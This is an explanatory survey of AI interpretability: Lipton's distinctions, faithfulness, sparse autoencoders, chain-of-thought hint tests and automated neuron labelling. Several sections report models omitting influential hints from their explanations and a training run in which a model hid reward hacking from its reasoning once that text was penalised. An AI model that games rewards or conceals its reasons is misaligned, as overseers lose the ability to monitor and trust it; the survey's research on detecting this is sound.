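# Explaining What a Trained Model Does: Text Descriptions, Visualisation of What It Has Learned, and Gradient Explanations of Single Predictions

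## What it means to explain a trained model

Explaining a trained model means giving people an account of how a machine-learning system gets from its input to its output. Developers build a neural network by choosing a general form of calculation, supplying examples, and letting a training algorithm adjust millions or billions of numbers until the outputs match the examples well enough. They don't write the rules the network uses to spot a tumour in a scan or continue a sentence. The final numbers determine exactly what the model will do, but a person can learn almost nothing by reading them, which is why an explanation is needed. The field that works on this problem is called interpretability or explainable AI, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

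Good test scores do not remove the need for explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The data contained this pattern because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. Test cases drawn from the same records could not expose the problem, because they contained the same pattern.

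### A model small enough to check by hand

An imaginary credit model with three inputs is enough to introduce the basic terms. The inputs are an applicant's income *a*, savings *b* and debt *c*, on an arbitrary scale. The model computes two intermediate numbers and then a score:

h1 = ReLU(1 − a − b)

h2 = ReLU(c − 0.5)

s = 1 − 2·h1 − h2

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. So h1 measures how far income and savings together fall short of 1, and h2 measures how far debt exceeds 0.5. The bank approves the loan if s is above 0.

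| Applicant | Income a | Savings b | Debt c | h1 | h2 | Score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | approved |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 | refused |

The constants in the formulas, such as the −2 in front of h1, are the model's *parameters*, or weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every applicant. The values of h1 and h2 are *activations*, which the model computes separately for each applicant. The score is the *output*.

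A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Applicant B's income and savings fall short of the threshold, so a small increase in income reduces h1 by the same amount and raises the score s by twice that amount. The gradient of s with respect to income is therefore 2. It is also 2 for savings, and −1 for debt. Applicant A is well above the threshold, so A's gradients for income, savings and debt are 0, 0 and −1. Parameters have gradients too. The gradient with respect to the weight −2 equals h1, which is 0.6 for B and 0 for A.

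### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton's main contribution was to separate two things that people had been calling interpretability. The first, *transparency*, means understanding the mechanism itself. This can mean being able to work through every step of the whole model in reasonable time, or understanding its individual parts or the training algorithm. The credit model is transparent in the most demanding of these senses. But Lipton argued that no type of model is transparent by nature. A deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and even a single weight in a linear model can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age or a weak immune system.

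A *post-hoc explanation* takes the trained model as it is and extracts something useful from it, without making the model simpler. Lipton compared this to the way people explain themselves, since the process by which someone decides and the process by which they later justify the decision may well be distinct. He distinguished text explanations, visualisations of what a model has learned, and local explanations of single predictions (he also lists explanation by example, which points to similar cases). For applicant B they would look like this:

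- A text explanation might read: "Refused mainly because income and savings together are too low."
- A drawing of the weights, with each unit shaded by its activation, would show income and savings running into one strongly lit unit, and a line from that unit to the score twice as thick as the one from the debt unit.
- The gradients 2, 2 and −1 would indicate that an extra 0.1 of income or savings raises the score by 0.2, while 0.1 less debt raises it by only 0.1.

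An explanation is *local* if it concerns one prediction and *global* if it concerns the model's behaviour in general. A local explanation may not hold for other inputs. Lipton warned that a saliency map, which displays the gradient for every pixel of an image, can look very different once a single pixel changes. In the credit example, a loan officer who had seen only A's gradients would wrongly conclude that income and savings have no effect on the model's predictions.

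Later authors mostly kept Lipton's division but disagreed about its use. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argued that most of the methods then in use produced simplified models rather than explanations in the ordinary sense. Like Newtonian physics, these models are dependable within a certain range and wrong outside it. An expert who knows the range can use such a model to answer "what if" questions, but it may mislead a lay person who does not. They also complained that the field rarely tested where its approximations failed.

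Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed some 400 publications, kept all of Lipton's post-hoc types and added two. Explanation by simplification rebuilds the model in a simpler form, and feature relevance scores each input by its influence on the output. The types overlap, since a gradient is both a local explanation and a relevance score. They also defined an explanation as something that makes a model clear to a particular audience. The numbers 2, 2 and −1 may explain the credit model to its developer but not to applicant B.

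*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a field that had by then split firmly into two camps. One holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and the other that black-box models can be explained too, though with difficulty. Madsen and colleagues saw few successes in either camp. They say the camps disagree about how anyone can be sure that an explanation accurately describes the model.

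### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the bank tells applicant B that it refused the application because B's debt is too high. Banks do refuse people for that, so the explanation is *plausible*, meaning that people find it convincing. But it is not *faithful*, meaning that it does not reflect what the model computed. With the debt at zero and everything else unchanged, B's score would be −0.2, and the bank would still refuse.

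Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, used this distinction between faithfulness and plausibility to advise on how to test explanations. They worried that a judge, for example, might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend alongside a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it, which may be worse than no explanation. They also argued that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility and cannot establish faithfulness, because anyone able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model.

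Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not show whether they reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had no connection with the model's reasoning.

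Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests. The first is that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs must use similar reasoning for them. The third is that each part of the input contributes to the decision independently, which justifies testing an explanation by erasing the parts it marks as important and checking whether the decision changes.

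Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse the assumption of independence, and applicant A is an example of how it can fail. A's score stays at 0.5 if either income or savings alone is set to zero, but drops to −1.5 if both are. Neither input would appear to matter in an erasure test that removed one at a time.

Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that depends on the model and the inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this view to recent tools that translate a model's activations into sentences, and adds that any check must be able to refute an explanation as well as support it.

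### Inside a language model

Most of today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a way that has become standard among people who study the insides of these models. The model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately, using neurons that work much like h1 and h2.

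Both parts read the vector at a position and add their result back to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the *residual stream*:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine how likely each token is to come next. A transformer without any layers would apply the unembedding directly to the first vector, so it could learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

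The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. MLP neurons differ because a function such as ReLU acts on each one separately, which makes it at least possible that each stands for one thing.

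A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite a neuron in an image model that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called *polysemantic*, and an accurate label for one has to list unrelated things.

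One explanation is that the network has more to represent than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks that had to represent five *features*, or properties of the input, in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, as directions that were not all at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. These features interfere with one another, since one active feature makes several others appear weakly active, but the interference does little harm because rare features seldom occur together.

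Superposition is probably not the only cause of neurons with several meanings. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition.

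### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that run across many neurons, one can try to recover the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites an activation vector **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant vector, each **d** is a fixed direction from a large dictionary and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, never below zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so that only a few features account for any one input.

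Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features trained on 8 billion activation vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the same approach, which another group developed independently. One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and no single neuron had the same function.

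To see whether the typical feature was as clear, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a guess about it, while the median feature sample scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater scoring 162 features and neurons. The scores are also human judgements, which measure plausibility according to Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. The removal experiments are better evidence of faithfulness because they test the effect of changing the model's own computation.

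More recent work suggests that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations quite well from features other than the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four current SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all from among the most frequent. The best design recovered 43%.

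The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or kept them close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72. The mildest restriction still allows a good deal of learning, because a direction can move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point falls to 0.8. Even so, a high interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the units the model itself uses.

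Neurons may be more usable than their mixed meanings suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They kept a small set of MLP neurons active and held all the others at their average values. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and they needed a similar number of SAE features to do the same. Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own units, whereas an SAE always leaves part of the activation unexplained.

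## Models that justify decisions in words

Early systems that explained a neural network in sentences used two models, one to make the decision and another, trained on explanations people had written, to supply the reasons. Lipton's example was a game-playing program by Krening and colleagues (2016). One network learned by trial and error which moves earned the most reward, and a second turned the first network's internal state into a sentence about strategy. The developers trained the second network to assign the highest possible probability to human players' explanations. Lipton warned that its sentences might not describe the program's decisions faithfully, however plausible they appeared.

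### Reasons learned from people

Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built an explainer for a network that identifies bird species in photographs. They wanted sentences that were true of the particular photograph and also mentioned what sets the species apart. An ordinary caption such as "a black bird on a branch" meets only the first requirement. Their explainer receives the photograph and the species that the classifier chose, and writes a sentence word by word. Its training minimises

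loss = relevance loss − λ · average reward

The relevance loss is low when the explainer gives a high probability to each word of a sentence that a person wrote about the photograph. The explainer also produces a complete sentence of its own, and a separate classifier predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward increases with the probability that the classifier gives to the correct species. The constant λ sets the balance between the loss and the reward.

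The reward applies to whole sentences because single words rarely identify a species. Many birds are black, for example, but "This is an all black bird with a bright red eye" picks out the Bronzed Cowbird. The explainer draws its words at random from its own probabilities, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass through this random sampling. The developers therefore used REINFORCE, which makes sentences more probable in proportion to the reward they earned.

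A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), added a check on accuracy. Rules extract phrases such as "red eye" from the sentence, and another model tests whether each phrase matches something in the photograph.

None of this connects the sentence to the classifier's calculation. Suppose the classifier recognised cowbirds by the grass they usually stand in. The people who wrote the training sentences never saw the classifier, so they described the bird. A sentence about the red eye would resemble theirs, identify the species and match the photograph. It would probably score better than a sentence about the grass, even though the grass is what the classifier used.

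The same problem affects *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a much larger collection of explanations covering about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. According to *NILE* (2020), which used the collection to train its own explainers, crowd workers highlighted the words that could explain the correct label and then wrote an explanation using those words. The workers were therefore explaining why the label is correct, which need not be why a model chose it. A model might label a pair a contradiction merely because the second sentence contains "nobody", and the explainer would still learn to give the crowd worker's reason.

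The usual evaluation did not catch this either. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that automatic scoring of e-SNLI explanations is unreliable because people word them so differently, so researchers pick 50–100 of the human explanations at random and compare them with the system's by hand. Systems were thus both trained and tested on how closely their explanations resembled human ones, and that resemblance shows only that an explanation is plausible.

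### Planting a hint

A large language model can answer a question and explain its answer in the same text, without a second network. Researchers call this a self-explanation. It may follow the answer or precede it as a *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, mostly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

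A chain of thought has a better claim to faithfulness than an explanation added afterwards, since the model takes its own written steps as input when it produces the answer. But the answer can also depend on parts of the prompt that the steps never mention. Researchers test for this by planting something in the prompt:

1. They put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. They repeat the question with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert favours it.
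3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the explanations in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed answers to authority figures, or arranged the examples in the prompt so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. These cues shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

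Anthropic's Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, the hints that had changed the model's answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a longer chain is not a sign of a more faithful explanation. The researchers also studied models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and found that their reasoning included the hints in under 2% of cases.

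Although these rates are low, Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training, even after allowing for false positives. They suspect the cause is rule-based reward, which scores answers by fixed rules.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of those that appealed to a user's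 or expert's opinion.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence but suppress it in what they show the user. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

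These percentages depend on how acknowledgements are detected. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three automated detection methods to the same outputs and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The ranking of the models also changed with the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by another, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Differences in scoring may therefore partly explain why Young's rates are much higher than Anthropic's 25% and 39%.

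*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper sceptical of self-explanations, points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. A switch to the hinted option in a single pair of runs may therefore be due to chance rather than the hint. Young reduced this problem by using settings that make outputs as repeatable as possible. The position paper adds that merely asking for an explanation can make a model less accurate, in which case the explanation comes from a model that is not behaving quite as it normally would.

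Another limit of hint tests is that they work only on models that are swayed by the hints, and newer models are swayed less and less. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and cites Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. Even if a model mentioned every hint, the test would cover only the influence that the researchers planted, not the others behind the answer.

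### Predicting answers to altered questions

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. In the imaginary credit model, the faithful explanation of applicant B's refusal was low income and savings, and the merely plausible one was high debt. We can test both on two altered versions of B, one with no debt and one with an income of 0.5 instead of 0.2. A reader who trusts the faithful explanation will expect a refusal for the first and may well expect an approval for the second. The model's scores are −0.2 (refusal) and 0.1 (approval), so both predictions are right. A reader who blames the debt will get both wrong.

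*Counterfactual simulatability* is the degree to which a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to altered inputs, called counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues tested it on 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second language model, the predictor, received the question, the answer and an altered question, and predicted the first model's answer to the altered one, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then checked both predictions against the first model's actual answer.

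The guess without the explanation is essential. Two similar patients usually get the same answer, so a predictor can do well by repeating the original one. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured how much of the remaining error the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 33%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation made the predictor less accurate.

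Poorly chosen altered questions can undermine such a test. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will judge a pea as heavy as a dollar bill, a reader needs to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. Random edits can produce patients who make no medical sense. The researchers avoided both problems by using pairs of real records that differed in at most two characteristics. They collected 7,000 pairs from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors.

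Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Gains also varied widely by subject. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes, but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one group of people or another.

One of those dilemmas shows how an explanation can fail. A car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer, which happened in about 5–15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. Concealed bias was not the usual reason. When models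 predicted people's incomes, for instance, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in race, sex or age made no difference.

Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have produced a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the explanations.

A stronger objection is that any sensible explanation might help, whichever model wrote it. Language models learn from similar text and may judge heart patients in similar ways, so one model's explanation could fit another's decisions. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

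| Family of the model | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better than an outsider's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Access to their own reasoning traces may account for part of the advantage, but the Gemma models, which write no such traces, also had one. The outsider's explanations still delivered roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of it came from good general reasoning about the case, and only a small part depended on the explanation coming from the model that had made the decision.

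An explanation can predict a model's answers well by summarising how it tends to answer, without describing the computation that produces those answers. Such a summary may be enough for someone who wants to know how the model will treat similar patients, but it will not be enough for someone who wants to know whether the model is hiding something. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only situations in which models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

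### Training on measured answers

If resemblance to human explanations is the wrong training target, one can try to replace it with facts about the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this by running experiments on a target model, turning the results into sentences, and training an explainer model to produce those sentences. They used three kinds of ground truth:

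- *Descriptions of features.* The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and has to describe the text that activates it. The correct answers are existing labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder.
- *Swapped activations.* The target reads "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace one of its activations with the corresponding activation from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, and to what. The explainer has to predict the result. This kind of experiment is called activation patching.
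- *Removed hints.* The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers remove the hint and record the new answer, which the explainer again has to predict.

The last task uses the hint test for training. The experiment has already shown whether the hint mattered, so the explainer gets no reward for an explanation that merely sounds reasonable.

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. For the two experiments with a definite outcome, they used Qwen3-8B as the target and counted how often the explainer predicted the entire result correctly:

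| Explainer | Swapped activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made by far the largest difference. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the answer changed in about half. The choice of explainer model also mattered, particularly for the hints, where Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.1-8B by 25 points.

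Li and colleagues say that they use the term "itself" loosely. The target stays fixed while training changes the explainer, so by the end they are two different models with a common origin. The team's results on features suggest that this common origin is what matters. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, an explainer built from the same model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the existing labels, and one built from Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Explainers built from two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1.

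The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to read the target's activations. It reached 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. An explainer seems to do well when it represents things much as the target does. This advantage is more modest than human self-knowledge, but it is useful because the Llama-3.1-8B explainer reached 71–89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, with 0.8% of the training data.

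The method can be only as good as its ground truth. The outcome of a swap or a removal is a fact about the target model, but a feature label is itself an interpretation. Li and colleagues found the existing labels so noisy that their trained explainer was slightly better than the labels at predicting when a feature would be active. The explainers also learned to answer narrow questions about specified interventions, and explaining in general why a model refused a loan is a broader task. Natural language autoencoders, which translate whole activations into text, attempt something more open-ended. Li and colleagues recommend checking models' self-descriptions against more rigorous methods wherever the stakes are high.

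### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also make explanations less faithful if it rewards or penalises a model for what its reasoning contains. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an example that Google came across by accident. In one training run, a penalty for *reward hacking* also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

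Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the detailed figures. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's output. Anyone who monitored the run by reading the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. But the solutions showed 26% more of the characteristics associated with hacking, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

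This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, and there mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The model therefore probably stopped mentioning hacking because of the penalty on the text, not because of reinforcement learning in general. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and leaving it out does not lower its score. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

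## Written labels for neurons and features

Li and colleagues needed a written description of each feature to train their explainer. A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features, so people cannot write all these descriptions by hand. Since 2023, researchers have mostly had other language models write them.

### Explain, simulate, score

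Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure that most later work builds on. It deals with one neuron at a time:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and pick out the passages that excite the neuron most.
2. Show these passages and the neuron's activations to a second model, the explainer, and ask it for a short label.
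3. Give the label to a simulator, a model that has not seen the activations, and have it predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token of some other passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the label's score.

Suppose the test passage is "See you on Friday night" and the explainer has proposed three labels. With invented activations on a scale from 0 to 10, the scores would be:

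| | See | you | on | Friday | night | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "words about time" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Predicted from "arranging to meet" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.53 |

The first step in calculating the first score is to subtract the average, which is 2 in both rows. This leaves −2, −2, −2, 6, 0 for the real activations and −2, −2, −2, 8, −2 for the predictions. Multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives 60. The sums of squares for the two rows are 48 and 80, and dividing 60 by the square root of 48 × 80 gives 0.97. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

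GPT-4 wrote and scored labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The average score was 0.151, and OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI found most of these well-explained neurons not very interesting.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce had an explainer write many candidate labels for each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. Candidates for the same neuron could score very differently. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a label about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The team then trained the explainer on the highest-scoring labels so it would need fewer attempts, and trained a small simulator to make scoring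 cheaper. They labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in the model for about 5 cents each.

On 100 of these neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's labels scored 0.55, but the explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron and the expert made about three. The simulator had also been trained on labels much like the ones it was scoring. With a simulator that had no such training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's. The automatic labels still scored higher, but because changing the simulator lowered the scores of the same labels so much, scores from studies with different simulators are not comparable.

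### False alarms and missed activations

A label can score well and still be wrong about much of what a neuron does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for words that made the neuron fire and checked whether the label covered them.

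When a label predicted that its neuron would fire, the neuron fired only 64% of the time, and the labels predicted only 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but did not fire on "Thursday" in another sentence. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The original score missed such errors because of the passages it used, five that excited the neuron most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, but the score suffers only if one of the random passages contains that number. If a share *p* of all passages do, the chance of this is

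1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

With one passage in a thousand, the error would go unnoticed about 99.5% of the time.

Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the GPT-2 labels contain the words "related to". Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing such explanations.

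For SAE features, researchers have largely replaced simulation with simpler tests. A feature is inactive on almost all text, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argued that a good label should above all separate text that activates the feature from text that does not. They proposed two main scores:

- *Detection* shows a scoring model the label and a set of whole passages, and asks which of them activate the feature.
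- *Fuzzing* marks certain tokens in each passage and asks whether the marks are in the right place. With the label "days of the week", a mark on "Friday" in "See you on Friday night" would be right and a mark on "you" would be wrong.

Detection tests whether the label gives the right kind of context, and fuzzing tests whether it gives the right tokens. A label that only names a common token can score well on fuzzing but badly on detection. Simulation has a similar weakness. EleutherAI, which developed the new scores, points out that a simulator could mark "stop" wherever it occurs and still achieve a high correlation, even if the feature responds to the word only in some contexts.

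Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels described the tokens that had activated the features. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so the two cheaper methods matched human judgement about as well as simulation did, or better.

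Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of examples also affects the label. A label based only on the passages with the strongest activations is narrow and misses many weaker activations. Examples from the whole range can make the label too broad. Testing a label only on the strongest activations would hide that it is too narrow, so they scored each label on ten passages from each tenth of the activation range, plus 100 passages that did not activate the feature.

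Labels typically score well above chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, where guessing would score about 0.5 on an even mix of examples. But randomly chosen inactive passages rarely contain near misses, so these scores may not expose the "2001" error, just as the original score did not. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs more work.

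### What a feature does to the output

All these scores concern the inputs that activate a neuron or feature, and don't show how the model uses that neuron or feature. As OpenAI noted in 2023, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the labels could find neurons that matter for a particular task. For instance, the model might have to complete "The year after 2023 is". The researchers chose neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept and replaced their activations with those they have when the year is 2000. If these neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, swapping the activations of neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than swapping those of random neurons. Neurons related to numbers did somewhat better.

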